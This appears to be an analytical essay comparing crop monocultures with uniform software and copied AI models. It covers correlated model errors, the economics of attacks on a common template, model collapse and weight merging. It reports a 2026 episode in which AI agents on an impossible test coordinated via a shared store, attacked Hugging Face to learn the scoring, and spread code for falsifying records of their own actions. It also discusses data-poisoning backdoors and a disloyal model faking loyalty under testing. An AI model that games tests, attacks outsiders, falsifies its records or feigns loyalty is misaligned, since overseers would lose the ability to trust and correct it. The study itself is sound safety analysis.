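Many attacks depend on details unrelated to a program's purpose. In a buffer overflow, which Slammer used, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input and doesn't check whether the input fits. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and may redirect the program to the attacker's instructions. The attacker usually needs to know where things are in memory, and identical copies of a program tend to have them in the same places.

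Forrest and colleagues proposed keeping a program's function the same and randomising whatever the programming language leaves open. They altered a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes to each larger block of temporary memory. This stopped a simple overflow attack on a Linux printing program, and the two programs they timed ran about as fast as before. But they used only eight possible amounts, so an attacker's guess would be right one time in eight, and useful protection requires many more possibilities.

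Operating systems later adopted a stronger form of the idea, placing parts of a program at random positions in memory. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would include this randomization. According to eWeek, the announcement gave Geer a sense of "total vindication".

This artificial diversity can provide the many varieties that competing companies cannot. If each machine has one of a million equally likely layouts and a worm guesses a single layout, Slammer's R0 of 250 falls to 0.00025. The nearest equivalent in farming is a multiline, a crop whose plants differ mainly in their resistance genes.

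The calculation assumes that the attacker gets only one guess. If the program restarts with the same layout, the attacker can try again, and a separate flaw may reveal the layout. According to Schneider's report, a failed attack also usually still crashes the program. A crash is better than a break-in for someone protecting secrets, but not necessarily for an air force that needs its computers to stay on. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a version that does not depend on keeping the layout secret. It runs several variants of a program on the same input and watches for differences in their behaviour, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them with one input.

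Random memory layouts don't fix errors in a program's design. If a program gives files to anyone who asks, every copy will do so wherever its instructions sit in memory. Random layouts also don't protect against a stolen password or a flaw in a shared communication standard.

### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried to avoid shared design errors by having several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then both fail on only one in a million.

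In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, says this is far more shared failures than independence would produce, and mentions two 2026 repeats with AI coding agents that also found substantial shared failure.

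The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The chance that two programs both fail is

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate failure rates and the covariance measures how far they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each still fails on one input in a thousand overall. But both fail on one in ten thousand, a hundred times the rate for independent programs.

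European potatoes were a similar case, since separate varieties all lacked the genes to resist the blight. Counting varieties or programs therefore overstates the protection they offer. Ghanem cites theoretical work showing that deliberately different methods could fail together even less often than independent ones, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another. That requires choosing the differences for a purpose, as researchers do when they pick rice or wheat varieties for a mixture.

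### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. The update made Falcon on Windows try to read a value that did not exist. Falcon ran in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

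No attacker was involved, so the failure supports the claim that a uniform population shares its weaknesses but does not test the claim that enemies adapt to common types. Unlike a contagious disease, the fault reached all the affected computers directly from one source, through the channel that normally brings them protection, so slowing contagion would not have helped. Random memory layouts did not protect the machines either, because every copy was supposed to read the faulty file. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would have limited the damage while leaving the software uniform.

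Microsoft put the affected machines at less than 1% of all Windows computers. Falcon was rare on home computers but common in large organisations, so whether this counts as the failure of a monoculture depends on which population is considered. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* points out that there is still no agreed measure of when a monoculture exists.

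### Why uniform software persisted

As the biological analogy suggests, one flaw can expose a whole population, and a single shared component can be enough to expose systems that otherwise differ. Geer also reported that Windows drew nearly all the attacks on desktop computers, which fits the biology of common hosts. But the analogy was a poor guide to remedies, because the Slammer and Witty worms spread too fast for a modest number of alternatives to stop them, and separately written programs were less independent than their number implied.

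The analogy fails more seriously in describing what happens after an epidemic. Fusarium wilt ended Gros Michel's dominance of the banana trade, but no worm ended the dominance of Windows. An infected computer can nearly always be repaired. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, although the worm could return until someone installed the patch. A plant killed by wilt has to be replaced, and the new plant may have to grow in infected soil. Software companies could also correct a flaw and keep the rest of the product, while banana exporters had to give up the whole clone.

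Uniformity also remained cheaper. In his reply to Geer, Aucsmith compared a company's computers to an airline's fleet. Airlines limit the number of aircraft types they buy, even though a design fault could ground all the planes of one type, because each extra type makes the fleet more expensive to buy, operate and maintain. *Risks of Monoculture* adds that popular products have more support, and that individual buyers gain from uniformity even if the internet as a whole would be safer with more variety. A farmer who sows a mixture when the neighbours don't has the same problem.

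## Attackers that adapt to the most common mind

Slammer exploited an error in how a program handled memory. Attackers can also try to mislead a copied mind that reads messages and acts on them. Someone might find wording that makes one copy of an AI model reveal a password or pay a false invoice, and the same wording would probably work on many other copies. The attacker could be a person or a program that writes such messages automatically. A persuasive message could even spread without an attacker if the minds that accept it pass it on.

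### What Red Queen dynamics need

Parasites adapt to common hosts only under certain conditions, each of which has an equivalent for copied minds.

| Condition | Parasites | Attacks on copied minds |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers vary | Mutation and recombination produce new strains | People and programs try different wordings and methods |
| Success feeds back | Strains that infect more hosts leave more offspring | Attackers reuse and share whatever worked |
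| Targets differ in susceptibility | A strain infects some genotypes better than others | An attack works on some templates better than others |
| One type is common enough to specialise on | One clone makes up much of a population | One template runs a large share of all minds |

Human attackers can learn from failure more efficiently than parasites, because a person can work out why an attack failed and change it. Anyone with access to one copy of a mind can also practise on that copy in private, fail thousands of times, and use only the successful attack on the others.

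Copies of an AI model often choose their words partly at random, but this gives the population little protection. If a message misleads each copy one time in a hundred, any single copy will probably resist it, but an attacker who sends it to a million copies can expect about 10,000 successes.

A persuasive message could adapt without anyone directing it. If minds reword a message as they pass it on, the versions that more readers accept and repeat will become more common. When most readers run one template, the message will adapt to that template, much as a parasite adapts to a common clone.

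Attackers must also adapt faster than their targets change. An attack on an AI model keeps working until developers change the weights or operators block it some other way.

Copied minds could therefore face attackers that vary and learn at least as well as parasites do. The added danger of being common depends on the largest template's share and on how often an attack on that template also works on others.

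### When an attack pays

Suppose an attack costs C to develop and yields g for each copy it reaches. There are N minds, and a share p of them run the template the attack was designed for. The attack pays when

pNg > C

Suppose there are a billion minds, and an attack costs 1 million dollars to develop and yields one cent per copy. Reaching every mind would bring in 10 million dollars, so an attack on a single template is profitable only if that template's share of minds, p, exceeds 10%. Attackers who care only about money would ignore rarer templates, whose copies would escape this kind of attack altogether. Rare hosts seldom escape their parasites completely, because a parasite has no development cost to recover.

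This protection depends on attacks remaining expensive. If better tools cut the cost to 100,000 dollars, the threshold falls to 1%.

An attack may also work on some of the other templates. If it works on a fraction t of them, and they are all equally common, it reaches a share of the population equal to

p + t(1 − p)

This has the same form as the crop model for partly specialised races, where mixing varieties no longer helped enough once each race spread too well on the other varieties. The table shows how much diversity would make the attack unprofitable at a cost of 1 million dollars.

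| Fraction of other templates the attack works on (t) | The attack pays if the target's share exceeds | Equally common templates needed to make it unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11 |
| 5% | about 5.3% | 20 |
| 8% | about 2.2% | 47 |
| 10% or more | 0% | no number is enough |

At a t of 30%, the attack brings in at least 3 million dollars, however small the target's share is. Diversity limits the damage, because with twenty equally common templates the attack reaches about a third of all minds instead of all of them. The attacker still makes a profit of 2.35 million dollars.

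As t rises, being rare also gives less protection. A copy of the targeted template is certain to be vulnerable, while a copy of another template has a chance t of being vulnerable. If t is zero, the population resembles the matching-alleles model, in which parasites that suit one host type cannot infect another. If t is 1, all minds are equally at risk, however common their template is.

### How different are nominally different models?

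Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often language models make the same mistakes. The results indicate how much the models vary, but they are only an indirect guide to t because a wrong answer in a test is not an attack.

Running one model many times adds almost no diversity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) averaged 30 answers from each small model it tested to questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have reduced them by about three-quarters. The median model achieved about 2% of that reduction. The random part of each answer was close to independent, but it was much smaller than the error that the model's answers shared on each question, which averaging can't remove.

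Models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four possible answers per question, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

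Shared errors also weaken the defence of using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. A checker that shares the other model's weaknesses might likewise miss an attack that exploits them.

Forecasts show even closer agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of

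n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters. At an r of 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1.3. Three people with an r of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

How much models overlap depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 among eight of them. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 with each other, and each was about as weakly correlated with the other eight. Models with the same two names had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, so a pair can be nearly independent in one kind of work and strongly correlated in another. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that programs written by language models fail on the same inputs more often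 than they would if their failures were independent. The same was true of programs written separately by people.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and other recent ones, on mathematics problems and found that they all failed on the same problem about 2.5 to 3.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would predict. The estimate is based on only 17 such failures in one set of problems and 13 in another, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

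None of these percentages can be used as a value for t. An attack that depends on fine details of one model may transfer less often than an ordinary mistake, but an attacker can also test attacks on several models and keep the attacks that transfer. In the payoff example, a t of only 10% kept the attack profitable however many templates there were. The overlap found in these studies makes a t that high plausible for some kinds of attack, but doesn't establish it.

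### The problem of the baseline

To say that models agree too much, researchers need to know how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers. But one wrong answer may be far more plausible than the others, and some questions are hard for every model.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kinds of data, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. This is a serious challenge to the finding of the earlier study, which Garg had also worked on.

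The allowance for difficulty has a weakness, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models in a study were exact copies that always gave the same answers, every question would look either very easy, because all of them got it right, or very hard, because all of them got it wrong. Difficulty would then seem to fully explain why they agree, and the analysis would find no excess agreement.

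Jo and colleagues showed a milder version of this problem. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, 40 of them by the same method. When they analysed those 40 alone, the models seemed almost independent. The similarities appeared only when they added other kinds of models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. They could not tell whether the models on the leaderboard were really independent or so alike that their similarity was hidden.

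Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a baseline between these two. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how popular each question's wrong answers were among models in general. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar. Choosing less similar models was therefore associated with less excess agreement but did not eliminate it. Some of the remainder may come from question difficulty, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate and so doesn't fully account for questions that are hard for every model.

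This dispute matters less to an attacker than to a defender. An attack that defeats every model reaches just as many copies whether it exploits a hard problem or a quirk the models all learned from the same data. The defender needs to know the cause, because training models differently may remove a shared quirk but won't make a hard problem easy.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses when new training runs help, using simple programs that sort cases into two groups. Suppose one case in a thousand is of a rare kind. A training set of a thousand cases has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and ten models trained on such a set may all fail on it. If the developer instead collected a separate set of that size for each model, the chance that all ten sets lacked the rare kind would be about one in 22,000. Retraining on the same data helps only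 when failures come from random choices made during training. A company could therefore offer many templates trained on the same data and still give attackers something close to a single target.

### Messages among agents at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents influenced one another through messages and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages in a shared software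 store, and began to cooperate. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

About 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part. That group therefore accounts for at most about 50 of the agents that stayed out, and most of the rest were probably not active at the right time. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined. Others raised ethical objections but usually carried on.

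Successful methods spread from agent to agent. At least three agents worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions, but their methods did not spread. Another agent then posted a version with reusable code, which others copied and improved. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators read eventually used some form of the technique. This resembles the variation and feedback that Red Queen dynamics require, although the agents shared these tools deliberately and were not their victims.

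The messages may also have suited their readers. Many were so compressed that an outsider would struggle to follow them, yet agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

That explanation involves both the tasks and the models, and their effects are hard to separate. The agents had similar instructions, and many had impossible assignments and the same mistaken belief about how the test would be scored. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or repaying their help. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances. A group of quite different models might have behaved much the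 same way under these conditions.

The main set of records from the board covers 1,074 agents running the internal model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran the internal model, roughly 62% of its agents on the board took part, compared with roughly 29% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The models may have differed in susceptibility, but their agents may also have been active at different times or had different amounts of computing time left. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and caught it making errors.

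## Where copied minds differ from clones

A farmer whose crop is susceptible to a disease can't change the genes of the plants already in the ground. The operator of a copied mind can replace it overnight, restore an earlier version, or stop every copy at once. But people who attack copied minds can plan, unlike parasites, and minds that share a template might act together in ways that wheat plants can't.

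### Exact copying

DNA copying errors drive Muller's ratchet, but computers can reduce copying errors almost to nothing. Suppose a template is a file of 10 trillion bits, and each stored bit has an independent one in a million chance of damage. A single copy would have about 10 million wrong bits. If the operator stores three copies and takes the majority value for each bit, about 30 bits will be wrong. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit is about one in ten thousand. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* makes the general point that a fairly small amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount.

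The ratchet also requires a long line of descent, in which each copy inherits the errors of the one before. An operator who makes every copy from the same template avoids this, because an error in one copy never reaches the next. Even if copies did descend from copies, damage would be uncommon when errors are rare. Under Haigh's formula, one harmful error per 10,000 copies, each removing 2% of fitness, would leave 99.5% of the population with no damage.

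Exact copying therefore stops the ratchet, provided that someone keeps a sound original. But it also preserves any faults in the original, so every copy has them from the start. Someone can also plant a fault deliberately. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites a finding that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach models a rare behaviour. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), although the larger models had trained on twenty times as much text.

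### What retraining loses

Developers increasingly train new models on text that existing models wrote. The new model inherits from the older one only what appears in a sample of its output. If the sample never mentions some obscure fact, the new model doesn't learn it and can't pass it on. Researchers call the resulting decline over many generations model collapse.

Gilestro shows that the simplest version of this process is mathematically identical to genetic drift, the chance loss of gene variants in a finite population. If each generation learns from n samples of the previous one's output, expected diversity after t generations is

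H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

where H is the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already drawn the same connection to drift.

The loss resembles Muller's ratchet because once every model in a line has lost a piece of knowledge, none can restore it. The resemblance is only partial, since the ratchet is a buildup of harmful mutations, which Gilestro's model leaves out.

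Real networks can lose variety much faster than the formula predicts. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new generator only on digits the previous one had drawn. Within fifteen generations, thirty kinds of digit had been reduced to one. When real digits made up about 10% of each generation's training data, all thirty kinds remained.

In the mathematical model, the diversity preserved depends on the number of real examples in each generation, not on how much model output is mixed with them. One real example per generation preserves about two-thirds of the original diversity, and ten preserve 95%. Preserving rare knowledge takes far more real examples. If a fact appears in one real example in 10,000, a generation with 10,000 real examples still has a 37% chance of missing it.

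Several different models might also preserve knowledge that a single one would lose. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, which opens with the potato famine as a warning about monocultures. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote new text. The researchers pooled this text, shuffled it and divided it up again for the next round, for ten rounds in all. They measured how well the models could still predict human-written text.

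A single model did best only over the first two or three rounds. Over all ten, a group of four had the best average. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had little text to learn from, but it improved with time. When the models were somewhat larger, the group of sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the artificial text with human text helped, especially with a single model, but several models still did better than one over the long run.

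These results support diversity, but using more models also meant less training text for each, and Hodel and West think that training on a lot of poor artificial text is harmful in itself. In follow-up tests, they found that neither this nor any other single factor fully explained the differences. Their models also had at most about 355 million parameters, while they estimate that the leading commercial systems have around a trillion or more.

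Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, obtained a less encouraging result with eight different models from six organisations. In each generation, all eight trained on a shared pool of one another's text. Within five generations, the rate of common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand, and all eight models changed in much the same way. When one model, Phi-2, wrote 90% of the pool instead of an equal share, the group changed more slowly, ending about two and a half generations behind, but moved no closer to Phi-2's own style.

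The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Hodel and West measured how well models predicted human text, while Liu and Han mainly measured style and kept the number of models fixed. But Liu and Han show that eight different models are not enough to prevent drift.

They also restarted every model from its original weights in each generation, and the drift continued because the text carried it forward. A preserved template therefore protects only against bad copying, and developers also need to preserve human writing to protect against bad training data. In Liu and Han's experiment, filling a quarter or half of the pool with human text slowed the drift.

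### Passing on what one copy learns

A potato plant that survives a blight can't pass whatever protected it to its neighbours, but a model can pass on what it has learned because its successor can start from the same file of weights. Gilestro compares this to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which the naturalist Lamarck proposed and biologists rejected.

Developers can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which is the closest equivalent to sex. Gilestro followed three lines of a small language model for six generations, teaching each line a new skill in every generation. The table shows the lines' average accuracy on all six skills at the end.

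| Rule for merging | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 79% |
| Merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Always merge with another current line | 27% |

Merging gave the lines an early lead because each could gain skills it had not yet learned. The lead disappeared as every line learned every skill, and compulsory merging then became very harmful.

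Gilestro's other experiments suggest why some merges fail. Models that had trained separately for a long time often merged well, but models that had learned to answer the same kind of question in different ways did not. For example, one model might answer "yes" or "no" and another "1" or "2". But such conflicts did not determine when the compulsory merging collapsed, so they are only part of the explanation.

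These results are relevant to Hanson's doubt that emulations adapted to different tasks could merge back into one mind. Merging can combine narrow skills in small models, at least when the skills don't conflict. These experiments don't show whether it could combine the experience of two people's working lives, which is a much harder question.

Training on another model's output can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues told one model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers alone. In one test, the second model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when given the same background instructions as in training, but in 13% without them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can pass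 between models too.

This is a reason to test a model after it learns from another, but the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on a training method that adds a small set of extra weights and disappeared when they retrained the whole model.

### Diversity without sex

Maynard Smith's twofold cost of sex comes from producing sons, so it doesn't apply to copied minds. A developer can make a thousand merged models, test them all and keep the best, whereas an animal that reproduces sexually has to risk its offspring on whatever combinations it produces. Developers can also keep specialist models separate and send each task to the right one. Gilestro found that this method scored 50% on hard tasks, compared with 41% for a merged model.

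Both methods depend on a good test. In one of Gilestro's simulations, models scored only on their agreement with one another converged confidently on a wrong answer. The simulation more or less guaranteed that outcome, but an operator who uses models to judge other models could make the same mistake.

Deliberate variety protects against an attack only if the templates differ in whatever the attack exploits, and templates trained on the same data may not. The variety that gives the best protection could also make it harder for templates to share what they learn. Models that disagree are less likely to share a mistake, but Gilestro found across 39 pairs of models that the more often two models disagreed, the more a merge tended to damage them.

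### Repairs that reach every copy

Breeders needed years to move resistance to grassy stunt virus from a wild rice into farmers' fields, but an operator who finds a flaw in a template can correct it once and restart every copy from the new version. This is probably copied minds' greatest advantage over crops, and it matters more as the population becomes more uniform, because one repair then works everywhere.

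A repair helps only if it arrives before the attack has spread. Attackers can test attacks on a private copy until one works, so the operator may not learn of a flaw until the attack is under way. If each copy that accepts a harmful message passes it to one more copy every minute, the message can spread from one copy to a billion in half an hour. Developing and testing a repair would take much longer.

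The operator could stop all the copies while looking for a correction, which a farmer can't do with a crop. That would end the spread, but the copies' work would stop too. The more a society relied on one template, the more harm a pause would do, much as the failure of the potato crop hurt most where people ate little else.

The channel that delivers corrections can also deliver faults, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Sending an update to a few copies first will catch a fault that appears immediately, but it may miss a rare one. Suppose an update causes a serious error in one conversation in 100,000. A trial with 1,000 copies that hold 50 conversations each has a 39% chance of producing the error at least once. If the operator then updates a million copies, the error will occur about 500 times in the same period. A planted behaviour triggered by a particular phrase might not appear in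 the trial.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Operators can repair only the copies they control. Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download and run. They can publish a corrected version later, but can't make anyone install it. Stolen weights create the same problem. Hanson expects a few emulations to let anyone copy them, but thinks most will fear "mind-theft", because a thief could enslave or torture the copy or extract its secrets.

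Old copies can remain worth attacking long after a correction exists. In the earlier payoff example, an attack had to reach 100 million copies to recover its cost. But once the attacker has paid that cost, every uncorrected copy brings in further profit, even if few remain.

A released model's flaws can also pass to its descendants. Gilestro reports that Hugging Face hosted more than three million models by 2026, most of them derived from a few originals. Further training may remove a flaw or leave it intact, so the number of models is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses they have. Texas cytoplasm posed the same problem because many different hybrids shared that one component.

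Release has advantages too, since outside researchers can look for flaws before attackers use them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that open development of brain emulations would probably be safer if people can secure the computers that run them, but might be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured openness. The attacks on computer networks described earlier suggest that securing these computers well enough would be hard, particularly because a stolen emulation would be much harder to replace than a stolen password.

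### Restoring an old mind

Stored minds avoid many of the problems of seed banks. A file doesn't have to be regrown, it doesn't lose rare variants, and restoring it takes minutes rather than years of crossing. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy at least once every five minutes of the time they experience. An operator who discovers that an attacker has altered a mind could restore the last version saved before the attack.

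To restore a clean copy, someone has to know when the attack happened. If the alteration went unnoticed for a month, a month of archive copies may contain it, and restoring an older one means losing everything the mind has learned since. The older copy also still has its original flaws, so the same attack may work again.

An archived mind may also be out of date. It won't know about recent events, and the software that ran it may no longer work on new machines. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, describes this as a common way for unmaintained programs to fail. An archive therefore has to preserve the means of running the mind, or people have to keep updating it.

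Old templates may be less useful against attackers than old seed is against parasites. Mildew may have become worse at infecting the stored Moroccan barley as it adapted to newer genotypes. Human attackers, however, can archive their old methods as easily as operators archive old minds, and try them again whenever an old template returns.

### Do old minds grow inflexible?

Even a perfectly copied mind would age if learning made it less adaptable, as Hanson thinks it does. He expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries, because complex systems that adapt to one environment become harder to adapt to another. This process would differ from the ratchet because the damage would come from useful changes rather than copying errors.

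The computer scientist Lemire disagrees with Hanson. The Linux operating system began as one student's project for a single type of processor. It now has more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Programmers cope with its size by dividing it into parts that they can change separately. Lemire argues that if Hanson were right, heavily modified programs would age faster than rarely modified ones, but he believes the opposite happens.

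Hanson replied about a year later in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest. Architecture is everything else, and it becomes harder to change as more content depends on it. On this view, Linux lasted because its basic design suited a stable problem, and a problem that needed a different design would force programmers to start again. Hanson also points out that people start new systems so often that a taste for fresh code can't be the only reason.

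Hanson's distinction makes his claim more plausible but also harder to test, because any program that stays flexible can be counted as one whose architecture didn't need to change. Lemire's example of Linux is unrepresentative because it is one of the most successful programs ever written, just as Japanese knotweed is an unusually successful clone. A fairer test would compare how much work similar changes take in old and new programs, including abandoned ones.

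AI models provide a little evidence. In the lines that Gilestro never merged, accuracy on the first skill they learned rose slightly, from 85% to 88%, while they went on to learn five more. But the lines ran for only six generations, and the training included reminders of old skills.

If copied minds grow inflexible with age, their operators can restore a younger saved version, which is impossible with an animal. The operators would have to retrain it for the current world, and it would still have the same architecture. A society that kept restoring the same few templates might prevent each copy from growing old while the templates became steadily less suited to the world.

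### Copies that act together

Unlike wheat plants, copied minds might cooperate. Shulman argues that copies with the same values could work for a common goal without contracts or laws. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one trusted mind, and use them to enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or to maintain a permanent dictatorship. Rival governments could also form joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side watching for treaty violations.

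Such uniformity removes a safeguard that human organisations often rely on, the chance that someone will refuse. Suppose a mind has a 30% chance of being the kind that would report an illegal order. The chance that at least one of ten independently chosen minds would report it is 97%, but for ten copies that respond in the same way it is still 30%.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values would help minds coordinate as much as Shulman expects. Minds can want the same thing and still coordinate badly, because they know different things or face different local conditions. He observes that in both biology and human organisations, values match well within a body or a small team but much less well on larger scales. Detecting and correcting differences among billions of minds could be expensive, and contracts, property rights and trade already provide many of the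 gains that Shulman expects from shared values.

The two disagree mainly about scale. Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same job would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, and in his book he expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families. A few thousand copies in one important institution could do great harm without forming the worldwide organisation that he thinks unlikely. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together on roughly that scale, but they also shared instructions and a message board, so their common template may not have been the main reason they coordinated.

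Shulman proposes establishing a template's loyalty before copying it widely, partly by observing test copies in staged situations. The test is easy to repeat, and a correct result would apply to every new copy. But Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. A disloyal mind could therefore pass the test, and the operator would copy it a billion times.
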